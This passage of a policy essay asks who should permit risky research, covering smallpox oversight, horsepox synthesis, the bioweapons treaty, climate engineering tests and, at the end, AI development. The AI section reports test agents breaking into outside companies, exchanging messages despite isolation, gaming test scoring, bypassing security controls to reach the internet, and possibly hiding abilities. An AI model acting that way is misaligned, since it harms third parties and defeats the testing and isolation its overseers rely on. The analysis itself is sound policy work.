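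The clearest refusal came after a political debate. In 2004, Walgate's *Gene manipulation for variola?* reported that the committee had voted to let researchers genetically engineer the virus for the first time, by adding a marker that would speed up the search for drugs. Miller's *7 recommendations on smallpox* reported that the committee also wanted to let laboratories around the world work with pieces of up to a fifth of the virus's genome. WHO had not yet approved either proposal. According to the People's Health Movement, a network of health activists who criticise the programme, the committee had approved both genetic engineering of the virus and putting smallpox genes into related viruses, but both were rejected after a debate that reached the World Health Assembly. Hutson still marks the second as "not permitted by WHO". The activists say WHO then gave the committee a better regional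 balance and made its work more open.

The committee has found it harder to end research. It twice formally advised that the live virus was no longer needed to develop vaccines or diagnostic tests, yet it kept endorsing projects that used it for such work, and a new vaccine proposal was approved in late 2023. There were scientific reasons for this. Hutson reports that some antibodies recognised virus killed by radiation but could not capture the live virus, so a test developed only with killed virus might fail in an outbreak. The laboratories also told the committee that they use the live virus only at the last stage. But they have an interest in continuing the research, and they supply much of the evidence that it is necessary.

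In 2021 the committee's members included one official from each of the two laboratories. WHO now lists the laboratories' representatives separately from the members. Nearly all the members are scientists or physicians, and none is listed as an ethicist or a representative of the public. The committee has members from every region of the world, but it is far from the representative body that Annas wants. The Assembly is closer, because almost every country's government takes part.

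The Assembly has put off its hardest decision, whether to destroy the virus. According to WHO's *Advisory Group of Independent Experts to review the smallpox research programme (AGIES)* (2010), the Assembly ordered a major review in 2007 so that it could agree on a destruction date in 2011. It did not agree on one. In 2024 it endorsed keeping the virus and planned to revisit the question by 2029. The United States and Russia had both wanted to keep their stocks, and WHO could not have forced them to give them up because Assembly resolutions are not binding. The United States has since left WHO, in January 2026.

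### What horsepox showed

The committee can oversee only the virus stocks it knows about. Shinomiya and colleagues describe how six forgotten vials of smallpox virus were found in July 2014 in a US Food and Drug Administration laboratory that was not authorized to hold them.

A Canadian experiment exposed a bigger gap. Virologists at the University of Alberta made infectious horsepox virus from manufactured DNA, without a sample of the virus. Horsepox is a relative of smallpox and is not known to spread among people. Tonix, an American drug company, paid for the work, hoping to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. The team told the WHO committee about the experiment in November 2016, after making the virus, and published the result in January 2018.

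The researchers had consulted Canadian authorities, and they broke no WHO rule because the committee's mandate covers smallpox virus but not its relatives. The committee therefore could not ask beforehand whether the project was necessary, even though a safer smallpox vaccine was already approved in Europe.

The main danger was that if one team could rebuild a close relative of smallpox, another might rebuild smallpox itself, and guarding the two authorised collections would no longer be enough. WHO had anticipated this and convened two expert groups on the subject in 2015. The US National Academies have since concluded that it is now possible to engineer the smallpox virus, as reported in Healthcare Purchasing News' *Report Says Further Measures are Needed in the U.S. to Improve Smallpox Readiness and Diagnostics*. WHO forbids anyone to synthesise the virus, but it has no inspectors outside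 the two authorised sites and relies on governments to enforce the ban.

### A treaty without inspectors and guidance without force

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, covers far more germs than the smallpox committee does. Its more than 180 member countries promise never to develop, produce or keep biological agents in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes".

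Whether research violates the Biological Weapons Convention depends on its purpose, not its danger. A government that makes a pandemic virus for a weapon violates the convention, but a university that makes the same virus to study vaccines probably doesn't, even if its laboratory is careless. The convention wasn't written to control risky peaceful research, and it doesn't require anyone to apply for permission.

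The Biological Weapons Convention also has no system for checking whether members obey it. The Soviet Union helped create the convention and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Members spent years drafting an inspection system, but in 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspections would not catch cheats and would expose defence and business secrets. A member can complain to the UN Security Council, where five countries have a veto. When Russia asked the Council in 2022 to investigate its allegations about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine, only Russia and China voted in favour.

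In December 2022 the members set up a working group on strengthening the convention, including through verification. The group decides by consensus, and in December 2024 it failed to agree on a package of first steps. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with the help of AI. As of 2026 there is still no verification system. The working group may continue until the next review conference, due by the end of 2027.

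WHO took a gentler approach in September 2022 with its global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences. It asks governments, funders, universities, publishers and scientists to share responsibility for preventing both accidents and deliberate misuse, and gives them principles, practical tools and checklists to adapt to local conditions. A country with no rules on dangerous research could use the framework to write some. But the framework is voluntary, and WHO does not review individual experiments under it.

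### Cheating and detection

Annas and colleagues mention an objection by the biophysicist Gregory Stock, who supports genetic improvement. He argues that nobody could enforce a ban, because every country would have an economic reason to break it and capture the market.

This argument is more convincing for genetic improvement than for many dangerous experiments. A country might attract rich customers if it alone offered to improve babies, but if it alone made influenza viruses more transmissible, it would gain some knowledge and its own people would be among the first at risk. Governments should find it easier to keep an agreement when breaking it endangers them too. The Soviet programme shows that this is not always enough, since a government may want a weapon badly enough to accept the danger, or may expect its rivals to cheat.

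Detection is the harder problem in biology. Seismometers can detect a nuclear explosion, but a laboratory that makes a dangerous virus can look much like one that makes vaccines. Inspectors do better with a simple rule that doesn't require them to judge intentions, as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report on atomic energy pointed out in 1946. Any unauthorised laboratory with smallpox virus, for instance, is breaking WHO's rules. Negotiators could write similarly simple rules for mirror bacteria, but not for influenza research as a whole.

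Even without inspectors, a treaty would affect scientists who work in the open. They need grants, colleagues and journals, and most would not want to commit an international crime. Seed could announce a move to Mexico because Mexico might have let him work there. A treaty that nearly every country had joined would leave people like him few places to work, though it would do little against a secret military programme.

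### Votes and vetoes

The United Nations represents governments, many of which do not represent their people. Its General Assembly gives every country one vote, so Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, counts as much as India, with more than 1.4 billion. The 97 least populous of the 193 members could outvote the rest, although they contain less than 5 percent of the world's population.

Allocating votes by population instead would give India and China together more than a third of the votes, and smaller countries would be unlikely to accept that. A compromise is to require the support of a majority of countries that together contain a majority of the population, as the European Union does for many of its laws. This would not make undemocratic governments represent their citizens. A world assembly of people chosen by lot might represent them better, but it would have no army, courts or budget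 of its own, so it would still depend on governments to carry out its decisions.

If an experiment is legal until an international body forbids it, a country with a veto can keep it legal. Under the proposal to outlaw first, the experiment would be illegal until the body permitted it, so a veto would keep it illegal and disagreement between governments would favour caution.

But a veto can also block a useful study. One government might refuse to permit vaccine research in order to win a trade concession. A large majority, such as 60 percent of countries containing 60 percent of the world's people, would be safer than unanimity. The body would also need a faster procedure for emergencies, since a new disease could spread around the world while delegates negotiated.

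### A body strong enough to enforce its decisions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom explores how much enforcement humanity might need in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been beneficial or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear weapon at home. Among billions of people, a few would have used one, and no ordinary police force could have stopped them all.

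He hypothesizes that, if technology keeps advancing, the world will at some point gain abilities that make its devastation extremely likely, unless it changes how it is governed. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population. The world would need policing good enough to stop almost anybody before they act, and global government strong enough to stop countries from endangering one another. To show what the policing might involve, he imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones that computers and officials monitor constantly.

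Bostrom thinks the hypothesis may well be true but does not claim to have proved it. He accepts that such surveillance could help a tyrant take and keep power. A world government that became a tyranny might be permanent, because no free country would be left to resist it. Even a well-meaning world authority could make a mistake that applied everywhere, whereas today one country can learn from another's bad decision.

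A body that reviews research would need far less power than this. It could approve or refuse a short list of experiments and inspect the few laboratories able to do them, while national courts punished offenders. Its members could serve fixed terms, and its authority could expire unless governments renewed it. These limits would make it hard for the body to become a tyranny but would also leave it unable to stop a powerful country determined to go ahead.

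Whether such a limited body is enough depends largely on how many people can do the research. If an experiment needs a large laboratory and rare skills, inspectors can visit the few places that have them. If almost anyone could do it, licences would be useless, and only something like Bostrom's surveillance would work. The horsepox experiment suggests that re-creating smallpox is becoming easier, but people who try it without a sample still need manufactured DNA. If an international rule required every DNA supplier to check its orders, regulators could monitor those companies instead of everybody. The rule would be most useful if governments agreed on it before people could easily make such DNA themselves.

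## Who should permit climate engineering experiments?

Inspectors would have an easier job in climate engineering than in virology, because nobody could hide an experiment large enough to cool the planet. But no international body has the power to license such an experiment. Decisions about much smaller experiments have fallen to whichever bodies happened to have some authority over them, including a university's advisory committee and a Californian city council.

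Climate engineering is deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate. The most disputed form is solar geoengineering, which would reflect a little more sunlight back into space. Aircraft might spread tiny particles in the stratosphere, the layer of air above most of the weather, or ships might spray sea salt to brighten clouds. Morgan, Nordhaus and Gottlieb (2013), in *Needed*, have no doubt that reflecting sunlight would cool the Earth, since this happens whenever a large volcano puts enough material into the stratosphere. But solar geoengineering would not remove the carbon dioxide that causes global warming, and it could change where rain falls.

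### When a test becomes the real thing

Most climate engineering research is computer modelling, which can't hurt anyone directly. A small outdoor test might release a few kilograms of particles to find out whether a nozzle works or how the particles behave during their first hours in the air. Its effect on the climate would be far too small to measure. To measure how the climate responds, researchers would have to change the climate of a region or of the whole planet, and only tests on that scale could endanger populations.

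In 2010 Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, and three colleagues argued that such a test would be the same as deployment. One reason they gave is that when aircraft add sulphur to air that already contains a cloud of particles, the existing particles grow, and larger particles cool the Earth less effectively. Researchers could therefore find out how much sulphur they needed only by building and maintaining a full-sized cloud.

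The weather varies so much from year to year that it hides a small cooling. Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines released 20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere in 1991, and the planet cooled by about 0.5°C the following year. Eruptions in 2008 and 2009 released about 1.5 and 2 million tonnes, and scientists could not distinguish their effects from ordinary variation.

In climate models run by Robock and his colleagues, injecting 5 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide a year, equal to one Pinatubo eruption every four years, lowered the average global temperature. It also reduced summer rain in Africa and Asia, which could affect the food and water of more than two billion people. Limiting the test to the Arctic would not protect them, because the cooling would spread south and weaken the same monsoons. If a harvest failed, it would be hard to prove that the test caused it.

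Suddenly stopping a large climate engineering programme could also do harm, because the warming it had offset would arrive much faster than if the programme had never started. The Nuremberg Code requires a scientist to stop an experiment that is likely to injure someone, but a scientist running such a programme might have to wind it down over years while the injury continued.

*Can we test geoengineering?* (MacMynowski, Keith and colleagues, 2011) argues that tests weaker than full deployment could also be informative. In its simulations, a test with about a tenth of the strength needed to offset a doubling of carbon dioxide could tell us something useful about temperature within a decade, but regional rainfall could take several decades. Such a test would therefore reveal least about the monsoons, where the danger is greatest, and it would still deliberately change everybody's climate for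 ten years.

Nobody has shown that a climate engineering test would cause a famine. The Asian monsoon weakened sharply in the summer after Pinatubo erupted without mass starvation, but the weakening lasted only one season. A longer monsoon failure could kill millions of people, though extinction is much less likely.

### Norms borrowed from medicine

When climate scientists met at Asilomar in 2010, 35 years after the conference there on recombinant DNA, some ethicists turned to medicine for guidance. According to Mother Jones' *Rules for Planet Hackers*, they began with the Belmont Report, the 1979 American statement of research ethics whose three principles are respect for persons, beneficence and justice.

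One of those ethicists, David Morrow, had already adapted rules for human and animal research with two climate scientists in 2009. Morrow, Kopp and Oppenheimer, in *Political Legitimacy in Decisions about Experiments in Solar Radiation Management*, restate the result as three principles for tests large enough to alter the climate:

- **Respect.** Researchers must first obtain the consent of the global public in some appropriate form.
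- **Beneficence and justice.** They must protect people's basic rights, make the risks as small as possible in relation to the benefits, and aim to share both fairly among people, animals and ecosystems.
- **Minimization.** A test must not last longer, cover a larger area or affect the climate more than its specific hypothesis requires.

Minimization offers less protection than it seems to, because even the smallest adequate test of a hypothesis about the Asian monsoon may be enormous. The American "same question" rule for influenza research has the same weakness. Reviewers therefore have to rely mainly on the principle of beneficence and justice, which allows them to ask whether the question is worth the danger.

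Respect is the hardest principle to adapt to climate experiments. One person can join an antidepressant trial without exposing anyone else to the drug, but nobody can take part in a climate test unless everybody does. Morrow and colleagues compare such a test to putting fluoride in drinking water or changing the tax laws, which governments do without unanimous agreement. They conclude that a legitimate collective decision should replace individual consent, much as van de Poel did for new technologies in general.

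Morrow and colleagues take their test of legitimacy from the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane. Under this test, an international body needs the continuing consent of democratic countries. Morrow and colleagues would add at least the larger undemocratic ones, since so many people live in them. The body must also avoid serious injustice, keep to its stated mission, do more good than any feasible alternative, and be open enough for the public to challenge and punish its failures. A group of benevolent experts would lack legitimacy if nobody outside it could hold it to account, even if every government had voted to put it in charge.

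Morrow and colleagues looked for a model among existing and proposed institutions. They think the international atomic authority proposed in 1946 was too powerful for governments to accept. The treaties on nuclear tests are more promising because they forbid certain kinds of test without requiring agreement about the rest. The environmental rules for Antarctica are also useful because they require a country to publish an assessment before any activity likely to have more than a minor or passing effect. The assessment must consider the alternatives, including doing nothing, and the country must respond to comments, but it still makes the final decision. Morrow and colleagues suggest combining a ban on some classes of climate test with an open international review of others.

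Wong's *Consenting to Geoengineering* questions whether everyone would accept this substitute for consent. It distinguishes three kinds of consent. Explicit consent is actual agreement. Implied consent is inferred from people's behaviour, such as their acceptance of a technology that seems about as risky. Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to under suitable conditions. Explicit consent from everyone is impossible, especially since future generations would have to give it too. For implied consent, the risks of changing the climate may be too uncertain to compare with familiar ones. Hypothetical consent is also open to dispute, because people with different ideas of a good society may not agree on what a reasonable person would accept.

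Wong reads Morrow and colleagues as relying on implied or hypothetical consent to an institution. That may satisfy someone who believes in government by representatives, but probably not someone who thinks a decision is legitimate only if the people it affects take part in making it. Wong doesn't say which view is right. He argues that disputes about consent to a climate test are partly disputes about democracy, which an ethics code can't settle.

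A more practical objection is that some experiments may amount to deployment. Morrow and colleagues say that a body fit to approve experiments might not be fit to approve deployment, which could need stricter conditions. If Robock is right, a ten-year test of effects on the monsoon is deployment, and calling it research would let its supporters meet only the easier standard. The stricter standard should apply to any test that deliberately changes the climate.

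Research funders have begun to adopt parts of this approach for smaller work. The American Geophysical Union (AGU), a society of earth and space scientists, has published *Ethical Framework Principles for Climate Intervention Research*, which cover responsible research, climate justice, public participation, transparency and informed governance. Legal Planet's *An Ethical Framework for Climate Intervention Research* (2024) quotes the AGU's advice that funders require an independent body to approve research with significant risks before it starts. The article interprets this as a call for an institutional review board (IRB) or similar body to review every climate engineering proposal by default. American IRBs would need new instructions to do this, because their present rules cover only risks to human subjects.

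### Regulate the research or renounce it?

Five British academics wrote the Oxford Principles in 2009 for a parliamentary inquiry, and the British government endorsed them the following year. Rayner, Heyward and colleagues (2013), in *The Oxford Principles*, explain the five:

1. Governments should regulate geoengineering as a public good.
2. The public should take part in decisions. Researchers should notify and consult the people affected and "ideally" obtain their consent.
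3. Researchers should disclose their plans and publish all results, including negative ones.
4. An independent body should assess the environmental and social effects of the research.
5. Strong rules and institutions should exist before anyone decides on deployment.

The principles are deliberately general. To apply them, Rayner and colleagues propose a review, or "gate", before each stage of research, from computer models to field trials. The researchers would explain how they meet the principles, and the reviewer could refuse permission. A university ethics committee might be enough for a model. An outdoor test would need a funder or an independent panel, and a test that could affect several countries would need reviewers from all of them. Rayner and colleagues leave open whether any group should have a veto, and they assume that at least some research should take place.

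In *Solar geoengineering* (2022), Biermann, Oomen and colleagues proposed that governments renounce the technology. If it were used, someone would have to decide how much to cool the planet, where to release the particles and for how long, and who should compensate the victims. Poor countries would suffer most from a mistake, so the researchers think these countries would need enforceable control, including a collective veto. The researchers doubt that any country powerful enough to develop the technology would accept this. They also think no existing body could provide such control, since the UN General Assembly can't enforce its decisions and the Security Council can't act against its five permanent members.

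Hulme announced in *International Non-Use Agreement on Solar Geoengineering* that he and more than 60 other scholars had launched a campaign for a Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement. The campaign asks governments for five commitments: no public funding to develop the technology, no outdoor experiments, no patents, no deployment, and no support for it in international institutions.

| | Oxford Principles | Non-use agreement |
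|---|---|---|
| Computer models | Permissible, with open results | Permissible as climate science, but without public money to develop the technology |
| Small outdoor tests | Permissible after independent review | Forbidden |
| Tests that could affect several countries | Permissible if reviewers from those countries approve | Forbidden |
| Patents | Permissible, with limits on private control | Forbidden |
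| Deployment | Undecided until strong rules exist | Forbidden |

Biermann and colleagues make a strong case that nobody could govern deployment fairly today. Every weakness they find in the United Nations would also affect a decision on a climate-altering test. But their argument about fairness doesn't explain why governments should forbid releasing a few kilograms of chalk, which would not change anyone's climate. Their case for forbidding it depends on the further claim that small tests lead to deployment.

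The agreement would bind only the countries that signed it. Biermann and colleagues think even a partial coalition would discourage funders and scientists, and they cite the bans on biological weapons and Antarctic mining as precedents. But because of the unilateralist's curse, the countries most likely to deploy the technology are the least likely to sign. Careful countries that gave up research might know less about the technology than the country they were trying to stop.

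### Who has decided so far

In October 2010, the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity made the broadest international decision on climate engineering. Nearly every country has joined this treaty, but the United States has not. The members invited governments to ensure that no climate engineering that might affect biodiversity takes place until there is an adequate scientific basis for it. They exempted small studies in a controlled setting, provided these are thoroughly assessed first. The members reaffirmed the decision in 2024, but it isn't legally binding, and it doesn't specify whether a balloon in the stratosphere counts as a controlled setting. Governments have struggled to agree on anything further. In 2019, as Biermann and colleagues recount, the United States, Brazil and Saudi Arabia blocked a UN resolution that would only have called for an assessment of the options.

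SPICE was an early attempt by British scientists at an outdoor test. Three public research councils funded the project in 2010, according to *Time for a Government Advisory Committee on Geoengineering Research* in Issues in Science and Technology. The team planned to pump water up a hose to a balloon one kilometre above the ground. The project had a review checkpoint of the kind that Rayner and colleagues recommend, where reviewers postponed the test so that the team could consult more people. The project's leader cancelled it in 2012, partly because of a dispute over a patent application.

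In an experiment called **SCoPEx**, scientists at Harvard wanted to release up to two kilograms of chalk dust from a balloon and study how it behaved. The yearly amount in Robock's example is about 2.5 billion times larger. In 2021 they planned a first flight from northern Sweden to test the equipment, without releasing anything. The Saami Council, which represents the Indigenous Saami people of the region, and several environmental groups objected. They thought the technology carried catastrophic risks and would weaken efforts to cut emissions, and they complained that nobody had consulted them. An advisory committee that Harvard had appointed then recommended suspending the flight until the team had held discussions in Sweden. The Swedish Space Corporation, which was to launch the balloon, withdrew. Harvard ended the project in March 2024.

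The Saami Council had no legal veto, but its objection mattered because the committee and the launch company took it seriously. The flight posed almost no physical danger, so the result was far too strict as a judgment on the safety of one flight. But the council was objecting to the purpose of the whole programme, and no other body was asking whether people wanted the technology at all.

In April 2024 researchers from the University of Washington began spraying sea salt from the deck of a retired aircraft carrier in Alameda, California, to study machines that might brighten clouds. City officials learned of the spraying from the press and told them to stop. The city's consultants found no measurable danger to health, but in June the council voted unanimously against letting the work resume. Several members felt the researchers should have told the city beforehand. Journalists later obtained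 documents showing that the team had hoped to follow this work with a test over an area of ocean larger than Puerto Rico. The council could refuse the use of a ship in its harbour, but would have had no authority over the ocean test.

In May 2025, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk research, announced about £57 million for research on cooling the climate. Five of its 21 projects included small outdoor experiments, such as thickening Arctic sea ice and spraying seawater. ARIA requires the researchers to publish an environmental assessment and consult local people before they begin. A committee under the climate scientist Piers Forster oversees the programme, but it only advises ARIA and is not a regulator. Parliament exempted ARIA from the law that lets citizens demand documents from public bodies, so outsiders depend on what it chooses to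 publish. ARIA's process comes closer to the Oxford Principles than the American projects did, but ARIA still decides whether the experiments it funds can go ahead.

Private companies can avoid even that much review. American federal law requires people who try to modify the weather to report it, but not to get permission. Stardust, an Israeli-American company founded in 2023, has raised about $75 million to develop a reflective particle and the means to spread it. In late 2025 its chief executive said the company hoped to begin outdoor tests in 2026, keeping the particles inside an aircraft. The company says it will deploy its system only if governments ask it to. But its investors will profit only if somebody buys the system, which is the kind of vested interest that both the Oxford Principles and the non-use campaign aim to prevent.

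In 2024 the American state of Tennessee banned the release of substances meant to affect the temperature, weather or sunlight, and Florida and Louisiana passed bans in 2025. In Florida an offender can face five years in prison. Belief in "chemtrails", a supposed secret programme of spraying from airliners, helped build support for these laws. The bans have democratic authority, but they depend on the purpose of a release and not on its danger. A scientist could commit a crime by releasing a harmless spray, while a power station is allowed to emit far more sulphur as a by-product. A state also can't protect its residents from particles released elsewhere.

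Decisions about whether to permit climate engineering experiments bear little relation to how dangerous the experiments are. The outdoor tests that committees and councils have stopped were all too small to affect the climate, and nobody has clear authority over tests large enough to do so.

### Would research make deployment likelier?

Critics fear even harmless research because it may make the technology seem normal and give scientists, companies and officials a reason to want the work to continue. Oil companies may use it to justify delaying emissions cuts. There may also be no obvious point at which to stop. The National Academies' *Climate Intervention* (2015) quotes the legal scholars Parson and Ernst, who expect no clear boundary between rules for research and rules for use.

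Morrow (2014), in *Ethical aspects of the mitigation obstruction argument against climate engineering research*, examines the worry that research will weaken efforts to cut emissions. If solar geoengineering worked well enough, it might justify cutting emissions somewhat less. Weaker cuts therefore count as a harm of research only if governments end up with a worse overall policy than they would have chosen without it. That could easily happen, since a politician may use a hopeful result as an excuse to cut less long before anyone knows whether the result is right. But critics must show that the overall policy would be worse, not just that it would include fewer cuts.

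Supporters of research reply that ignorance is also dangerous. Hamilton (2012), in *Ethical anxieties about geoengineering*, lists the three usual justifications: the technology could buy time, help in a climate emergency, or be the cheapest option. The possibility of an emergency is the most persuasive reason for early research, because a government facing repeated lethal heatwaves might start spraying whether or not anyone had studied the consequences. Research can also turn people against a technology. Much of the case against solar geoengineering, including the danger to the monsoons, comes from modelling it.

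The evidence so far is mixed on whether small tests readily lead to deployment. Scientific interest revived in 2006, when the Nobel-winning chemist Paul Crutzen called for research, yet no government has deployed the technology since. SPICE, SCoPEx and the Alameda project all ended without leading to anything larger. But outside opposition stopped the Swedish flight and the Alameda test, and SPICE ended partly because of a patent dispute. Another project might face neither obstacle, and Stardust now has money and a commercial reason to continue.

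The reply about ignorance also gives less support to outdoor tests than it first appears to, because the most dangerous gap in our knowledge concerns regional rainfall, which we can't learn about by releasing a few kilograms of dust. Better models and closer observation of volcanic eruptions might reduce that gap without exposing anyone to a new risk, so the necessity condition favours doing that work first. Researchers can still use small outdoor tests to study particles and equipment. An independent reviewer with power to refuse these tests seems enough protection, provided that the researchers tell local people beforehand and publish everything.

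A test that would change the climate needs a different rule. Governments could ban all such tests now, by treaty, until a body with broad international support approves one. Annas and his co-authors wanted this rule for cloning. It would be easier to write for climate tests than for influenza research, because a treaty could limit the tonnes of material released. Morrow and colleagues think a climate agreement might also be easier to reach than the nuclear test bans were, since no country has the technology yet and the results would affect all of them.

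## Who should permit the development of more powerful AI?

AI companies are already training systems that their own chief executives describe as a possible threat to humanity. In the United States, where most of the leading companies are based, they don't need anyone's permission to train a more powerful one. The main worry is superintelligence, a system far more capable than people at almost every mental task. If its aims conflicted with ours, we might not be able to stop it.

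### An experiment on people who haven't agreed

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) compares releasing a new AI model to a taxi ride. The driver reaches a bridge that has begun to open and asks you and your family whether he should try to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but have a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. You would refuse. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks an AI company has an even stronger duty to hold back, because nobody can calculate its odds reliably, the lives of eight billion people are at stake, and the company hasn't asked them.

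Even if the company did ask, a claim by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy would cast doubt on whether consent could be informed. His *On Controllability of AI* (2020) includes a short proof that nobody can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. Anyone who could predict them could make the same decisions and would then be as intelligent as the system, which contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as smarter than any person.

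The proof rules out only exact prediction. A weak chess player can't predict a champion's moves but can predict that the champion will win, and Yampolskiy allows that forecasts can be better than chance. The proof also doesn't show that the unpredictable decisions would be harmful. But it creates a problem for informed consent, because developers may be unable to list the hazards of a system whose methods they can't foresee.

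Like van de Poel, Häggström asks for democratic consent rather than a veto for everyone. The consent would come through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. He thinks AI companies need it even if their systems never threaten anyone's life, because success would transform work and the rest of society. His argument therefore depends less on the danger of extinction, but it is also much broader and would apply to the car and the internet, which transformed society without a vote. The possibility that AI could kill everyone is a better reason to treat it differently from other technologies.

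### How much danger?

Some researchers deny that this possibility is serious. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2017) used a mathematical model of a reasoning program to argue that such a program could not greatly improve its predictions of the world just by modifying itself. He concluded that fear of a runaway superintelligence was misplaced and that policy on access to data deserved more attention.

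His argument covers only part of how AI now improves. Companies give new models more data and computing power, and use existing models to help build them. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code the company adds to its systems. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that AI can't yet build its own successor without human help but may be able to soon.

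Expert estimates don't settle the matter. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster from AI was 5 percent. Amodei has given a range of 10 to 25 percent. In a 2026 interview on the podcast The Great Simplification, Yampolskiy defended a figure above 99 percent, but explained that it expresses his belief that controlling a superintelligence is impossible. None of these figures rests on a record of accidents like the one biologists have for laboratory infections.

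People also disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Häggström discusses the "Faust parameter", the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's term for the highest chance of extinction a person would accept to continue developing AI. Aaronson put his own at 2 percent, because he hopes AI will protect humanity from other dangers. A 2 percent chance of killing all eight billion people alive means 160 million expected deaths. It is also nearly 7,000 times the limit of three in a million that Compton supposedly set for the first atomic bomb.

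Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each model separately. If every release carried an independent 2 percent chance of extinction, humanity would have less than a 50 percent chance of surviving 35 releases. Several companies each release several models a year, so they could reach that number quickly. He thinks that before developers release a model, they should have to show convincingly that the total risk is small.

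### How AI research resembles pathogen research

Yampolskiy tells both biologists and AI developers not to create anything that they can't control and that could kill large numbers of people. Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, propose a less drastic way to treat the two fields alike. They take seven categories that American advisers wrote for dangerous biology and adapt them to AI systems that produce text and images. For instance, the category for research that helps a germ resist treatment becomes one for research that makes a system's behaviour harder to predict or detect.

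The categories would give reviewers a starting point, but they cover too much. Grinbaum and Adomaitis count persuasive disinformation and faked videos among the harms, and almost any capable model can produce those. A reviewer who had to treat them as seriously as a threat to humanity would face the same problem as American officials whose rules put tuberculosis in the same category as a new pandemic virus.

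AI is also harder to govern than pathogen research because private investors pay for most advanced AI, whereas governments can stop much pathogen research by refusing grants. Anthropic alone raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

AI research is also hard to separate from AI products. An AI company trains a model, tests it, uses it for its own work and sells it to the public, whereas nobody sells the altered bird flu virus that a laboratory has studied in ferrets. A rule that applies only to products would come too late if the model were dangerous while still in the laboratory. Because the same model can write poetry, find flaws in software and help with research, a company can't easily remove the dangerous abilities and keep the rest.

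The necessity condition still applies to AI. Yampolskiy thinks society could get the benefits from narrow systems, such as a program that only works out the shapes of proteins. If the purpose is to cure diseases, such a program may be a safer alternative, but a narrow system won't always be. In October 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Mythos 5, a general model, had designed more efficient circuits for quantum computers across eight tasks. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that some of these designs improved on published ones by a factor of ten or more. A reviewer would have to ask in each case whether a narrow system could have done as well, and companies have little commercial reason to do so themselves.

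The two fields can also make each other more dangerous. Nextgov reports that Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed an open letter in June 2026 asking lawmakers to require DNA suppliers to screen their orders. The signatories feared that AI would give more people the knowledge to make biological weapons.

### Harm during testing

A company has to run a model to find out what it can do. Häggström pointed out in 2025 that this already exposes the company's staff to the model. He also argued that no set of tests can cover every situation and that a clever enough model might hide its abilities. In 2026 the danger extended well beyond the company's staff.

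In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. (An agent is a model that can take actions on a computer by itself.) METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought these agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

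The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found out that agents in its own experiment were probably responsible.

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, one of them for internal use only, had broken into three real organisations during tests that its staff had set up incorrectly. The tests dated back to April. Harmful software from one model had run on 15 systems. In September, an OpenAI model bypassed security controls and accessed the internet without permission while the company was still training it.

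These incidents show that a model can harm people who have never used it, even while its maker is only testing it. They do not show that an AI system could destroy humanity. The known victims were organisations with computer systems, and nobody reported any deaths. Yampolskiy concludes that tests may come too late, because a sufficiently capable system could escape during them. The incidents support the weaker conclusion that requiring permission only for a model's release is not enough, since outsiders may need protection before anyone applies for that permission.

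### Who decides now

AI companies mostly decide for themselves whether to develop more powerful AI. OpenAI, for example, wrote its own rules, called the Preparedness Framework. Under the first version, which Häggström describes, OpenAI tested each model for dangerous abilities in four areas, including hacking and weapons of mass destruction, and rated it from low to critical in each. The highest of these ratings became the model's overall rating, which determined what the company could do with it.

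On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the critical threshold for hacking. Two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers, but gave only a small group of testers access to the full hacking abilities. These precautions may have been adequate, but OpenAI had chosen the threshold, run the tests, judged the safeguards and approved the release of its own product. A university committee that reviews its colleagues' virus research has a similar conflict of interest, though it seldom has billions of dollars at stake.

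A company can also change its own rules. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that under the new policy Anthropic would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. In November it nevertheless put off training its next model for at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and bring the model's behaviour closer to human intentions. Smaller internal research continued. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. The precaution was costly, but it depended on the judgment of the company's leaders.

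The European Union has gone furthest towards binding rules. Its AI Act requires companies that sell the most powerful general models in Europe to assess and reduce large-scale risks and to report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a company or order it to withdraw a model from the market. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. Testing in real-world conditions is not exempt, but that category means planned trials outside the laboratory, so it is a poor fit for a test that was supposed to stay isolated and reached a real company by mistake.

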